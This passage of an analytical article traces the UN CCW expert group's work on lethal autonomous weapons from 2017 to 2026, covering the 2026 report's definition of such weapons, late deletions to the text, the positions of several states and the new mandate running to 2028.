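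His rolling text was also a Chair's paper, although its heading suggests otherwise. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with a notice that the Group had "provisionally found consensus" on the wording, but that no part was final until there was consensus on the whole text. Any party could therefore still reject any sentence.

The ISU's own papers are mostly practical, such as its notes on how to attend a session. The main exception is the 2023 compilation of definitions, CCW/GGE.1/2023/CRP.1. It is a reference list, and a state's inclusion in it does not mean that the state accepted a definition.

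Document symbols don't reliably show who wrote a paper. "CRP" stands for conference room paper and "WP" for working paper, and anyone from the Chair to a campaign group may have written one. The ISU compiled CRP.1 in 2023. In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will, CRP.1 was the Chair's background paper on human judgement and control. In 2026 it was the draft final report. UNODA lists five working papers for 2026, from Egypt, the Chair, the Human Flag Association, the Red Cross and Turkey.

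### The reports of 2017 to 2023

In its 2017 report, the Group concluded that the CCW was an appropriate framework for the subject, that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies fully to LAWS, and that states are responsible for the weapons they deploy. It did not agree on what LAWS are.

In 2018 the Group listed ten "possible guiding principles", and in 2019 it added an eleventh, on the interaction between people and machines. In condensed form, the eleven are:

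- International humanitarian law applies fully to LAWS.
- People remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine.
- Interaction between people and machines should ensure that any use is lawful (the 2019 addition).
- States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible human chain of command.
- States must determine whether a new weapon would be legal.
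- States developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security, hacking, proliferation and the risk that terrorists obtain them.
- Risk assessment should be part of design, testing and deployment.
- States should consider whether the technology could help them comply with the law.
- Policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human.
- The talks should not hold back peaceful uses of the technology.
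- The CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject.

Most of these principles restate existing law or describe good practice. None bans a weapon or specifies how much control a person must have, which helps explain why Acheson found the 2019 report disappointing.

The Group adopted no report for 2020, when the pandemic disrupted its meetings. The 2021 report was largely procedural, apart from the Chair's summary in its annex. In 2022 the Group recorded that states bear international responsibility for unlawful acts involving lethal autonomous weapons.

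The Group went further in its 2023 report. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* highlights the conclusion that states must comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle. The Group also agreed that states must not use weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and should, where necessary, limit an operation's targets, duration, area and scale. This was an early version of what delegations call the two-tier approach, in which states prohibit some systems and regulate the rest.

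Delegations nonetheless remembered 2023 for the text they had cut. When they discussed the next report in March 2026, Belgium said it wanted to avoid a "deleting through consensus spree", according to an automatically generated UN transcript. Belgium suggested a report that would preserve the rolling text without requiring every delegation to endorse every word.

### From rolling text to report

In den Bosch introduced the rolling text, a synthesis of states' proposals, at the Group's second session of 2024. By September 2025, Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, had called it a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number of states supporting the text at more than 70. Automated Decision Research is the research arm of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, which favours a treaty.

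The elements took up paragraphs 25 to 46 of the draft report of 7 July 2026. Parties sent written comments on the procedural sections over the summer and left the elements for the session. On 31 August, the opening day, the Chair issued new suggestions for paragraph 25, which characterises LAWS. The ISU sent out the revised draft on the Chair's behalf on the morning of 3 September, under the symbol CCW/GGE.1/2026/CRP.1/Rev.1.

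The first reactions were favourable, according to the United Nations transcript of that day. South Korea, Canada and France could accept the draft as it stood. Switzerland called it the minimum substantive basis for moving forward and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. Russia considered it a step in the right direction but had not had time to study the new wording. The United States mainly wanted to check that the draft stated existing law accurately, since the states taking part are parties to different treaties.

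The Group adopted the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on the evening of 4 September. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune, reports that the Dutch foreign minister announced the next day that 128 states had reached consensus. That is every party to the CCW, but consensus means only that none objected, not that all supported the text.

### How the 2026 report characterises LAWS

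Under paragraph 25, a lethal autonomous weapon system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be capable of finding, choosing and fatally attacking a target without its operator's involvement.

Before adoption, in den Bosch read out an understanding, recorded in a United Nations transcript, that the word "capable" applies to everything after it, including the manner of engagement. The purpose a system was designed for is irrelevant, and the Group had considered and rejected proposals based on purpose or primary function. A drone that can kill people would therefore count as a LAWS even when its operators send it against an unmanned radar.

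This was a compromise over the word "lethal", which the Group had struggled with for years. One delegate objected on 31 August that lethality has no legal basis in humanitarian law, according to a United Nations transcript of the debate. Another proposal would have limited the paragraph to systems that kill. The Group kept the word by referring to a capability to kill, so that the law would not depend on whether anyone dies in a particular attack.

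The Chair also explained that "specific group of targets" refers to targets that the people planning or carrying out an attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. A system that attacks only that formation apparently falls outside the characterisation, but a system falls within it if its users specify only a category, such as tanks, and it finds the ones to attack itself. This distinction may be hard to apply when a formation disperses or mixes with other forces.

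Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but the formula a mixed success. Sari's main concern is the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which tied them to the operation of the weapon. For example, a military weather station may send useful data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so under that wording the station would not have been part of the weapon system.

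The new wording is looser. In a network of sensors and weapons, one sensor may find a target, another confirm it and a third component attack it, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Sari argues that equipment that is not a weapon could therefore count as part of a LAWS merely because it might contribute to an attack. States might then have to include it in the legal review that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. In den Bosch maintained that the new phrase meant the same as the old one and avoided terms that delegations understood differently. Sari's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the words.

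### Law, human control, risk and accountability

In den Bosch summarised the other elements for the Review Conference's Preparatory Committee the following week. According to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, these elements affirm that humanitarian law applies to LAWS and contain related prohibitions. They also require control and human judgement, call for measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, and address responsibility.

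In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considered the prohibition in paragraph 32 of the July draft particularly important. The paragraph bars the use of LAWS when their effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It evidently stayed in the text, since Turkey listed it on the last day among the paragraphs containing the word "must".

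The December rolling text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, states should keep LAWS under a responsible chain of command, limit the types of targets and the duration and area of an operation, and prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission. They should also be able to deactivate a system in time or equip it to disable itself.

By the last day the word order had changed, and both the Chair and Turkey referred to "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer clearly describes "control". That wording would help a state that wanted to count automated safeguards as control.

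The measures on risk mostly concern knowing what a weapon will do. The July draft included testing in realistic and variable conditions, and required LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Some delegations objected that these were not agreed legal terms. In den Bosch kept the terms in his September draft and explained what each required. He also softened the duty to ensure that people understand a system, requiring only that it can be understood, because nobody can guarantee understanding. Armenia's comments that day indicate that the draft still contained safeguards against bias.

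The December text made states and individuals responsible at all times for their decisions about LAWS. It also required states to suppress violations and maintain effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents. In September the Chair shortened one of the last paragraphs, probably the one on investigations, to avoid what he called "interfering in internal matters".

### Austria's complaint about late deletions

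A comparison of the draft with the December rolling text supports much of what Austria told the Preparatory Committee about last-minute changes. However, some of the losses came earlier, and the draft also gained provisions.

| Subject | December 2025 | Later change | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components of a LAWS | "Functionally integrated" | "Operating together" | Between 5 June and 31 August |
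| Lethality | A system may count even if its use kills nobody | It must be capable of an attack that kills | Probably the final week |
| Scope of humanitarian law | Applies "regardless of the technology used" | Reference to technology removed | 3 September |
| Manufacture and transfer | States to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring LAWS that cannot be used lawfully | Paragraph deleted | 3 September |
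| Permitted targets | Use restricted to military objects | Restriction removed | By 7 July |
| Predictability and explainability | No express requirement | Requirements added | By 7 July |

The deleted paragraph on manufacture and transfer is the clearest case. It would have applied to states that supply LAWS as well as those that use them, and would have allowed states to keep a minimum number of unlawful systems for training and countermeasures. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion on the day, but none of them blocked the report over it. In den Bosch said the matter might return in future negotiations.

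Delegations may have cut more text during the final night of bargaining. On Thursday the Chair described changes to the elements up to paragraph 47. On Friday Turkey cited paragraph 46(a) as part of the recommendations, which come after the elements. If the paragraph numbers in the automatic transcripts are correct, delegations deleted or merged at least two paragraphs in between.

The restriction on targets had already been dropped two months before the final session. The ICRC wanted states to use LAWS only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A civilian bus carrying soldiers can be a lawful target because of its use, but it may be back in civilian service by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC asked delegations to restore the restriction and to ban LAWS that target people, but the Chair mentioned neither provision when he presented the adopted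 report.

The December text was never a firm agreement, so not every deletion broke a settled compromise. Still, the late changes mostly reduced what the elements would require of states. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly found that the report did not fully reflect the progress made in the Group, but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

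### Four governments on the report

Russia welcomed the report and hoped the Review Conference would endorse it. Russia also told the Preparatory Committee that its position had not changed. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions, thought LAWS could reduce harm in war, and wanted each state to decide how people should control them. It called the CCW the best forum for discussing LAWS and said that doing so elsewhere would be counterproductive.

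Turkey accepted the report on conditions that it asked the secretariat to publish. In its view, the word "must" reflects only obligations that a state already has, and Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It understood the provisions on control to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within a mission that a person had authorised. It also said that the Group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one. Austria wanted nearly the opposite, but both countries joined the consensus.

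The United Kingdom called the report a significant milestone and proof of the CCW's continuing value. It wanted a new mandate that built on the results and could win broad support, and it asked for legal, military and technical experts to stay involved. It did not call for a treaty in that statement. China, whose statement was the shortest of the four, supported developing rules for new technologies within the CCW and hoped the parties would negotiate a "mutually acceptable mandate".

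The report's two recommendations were compatible with all these positions. The Group asked the Review Conference to consider and endorse the elements, without prejudging the nature of an instrument or the result of future discussions. It also asked the conference to decide by consensus how the work should continue.

### The Review Conference and the next mandate

The Seventh Review Conference opened in November 2026 with the Russian dispute over observers unresolved. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the campaign's latest count of states in favour of a treaty. The ICRC had urged the parties to begin negotiating in 2027, and Austria had warned that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing.

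The parties reached a compromise on 20 November. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, the Group will continue drafting rules until 2028. The parties did not agree to start negotiating a new protocol, and they left the Group to recommend whether the rules should be legally binding.

Ziegler calls the outcome a minimal consensus, which is fair if it is judged against a mandate to negotiate a treaty. But the new mandate goes a little further than the last one, which only required the Group to formulate elements. Delegations now have two years to turn those elements into an instrument, and they can no longer leave its legal form entirely to others. The Group must agree on its recommendation by consensus, so Russia or Turkey could block a binding instrument, and Austria could refuse to recommend anything weaker.
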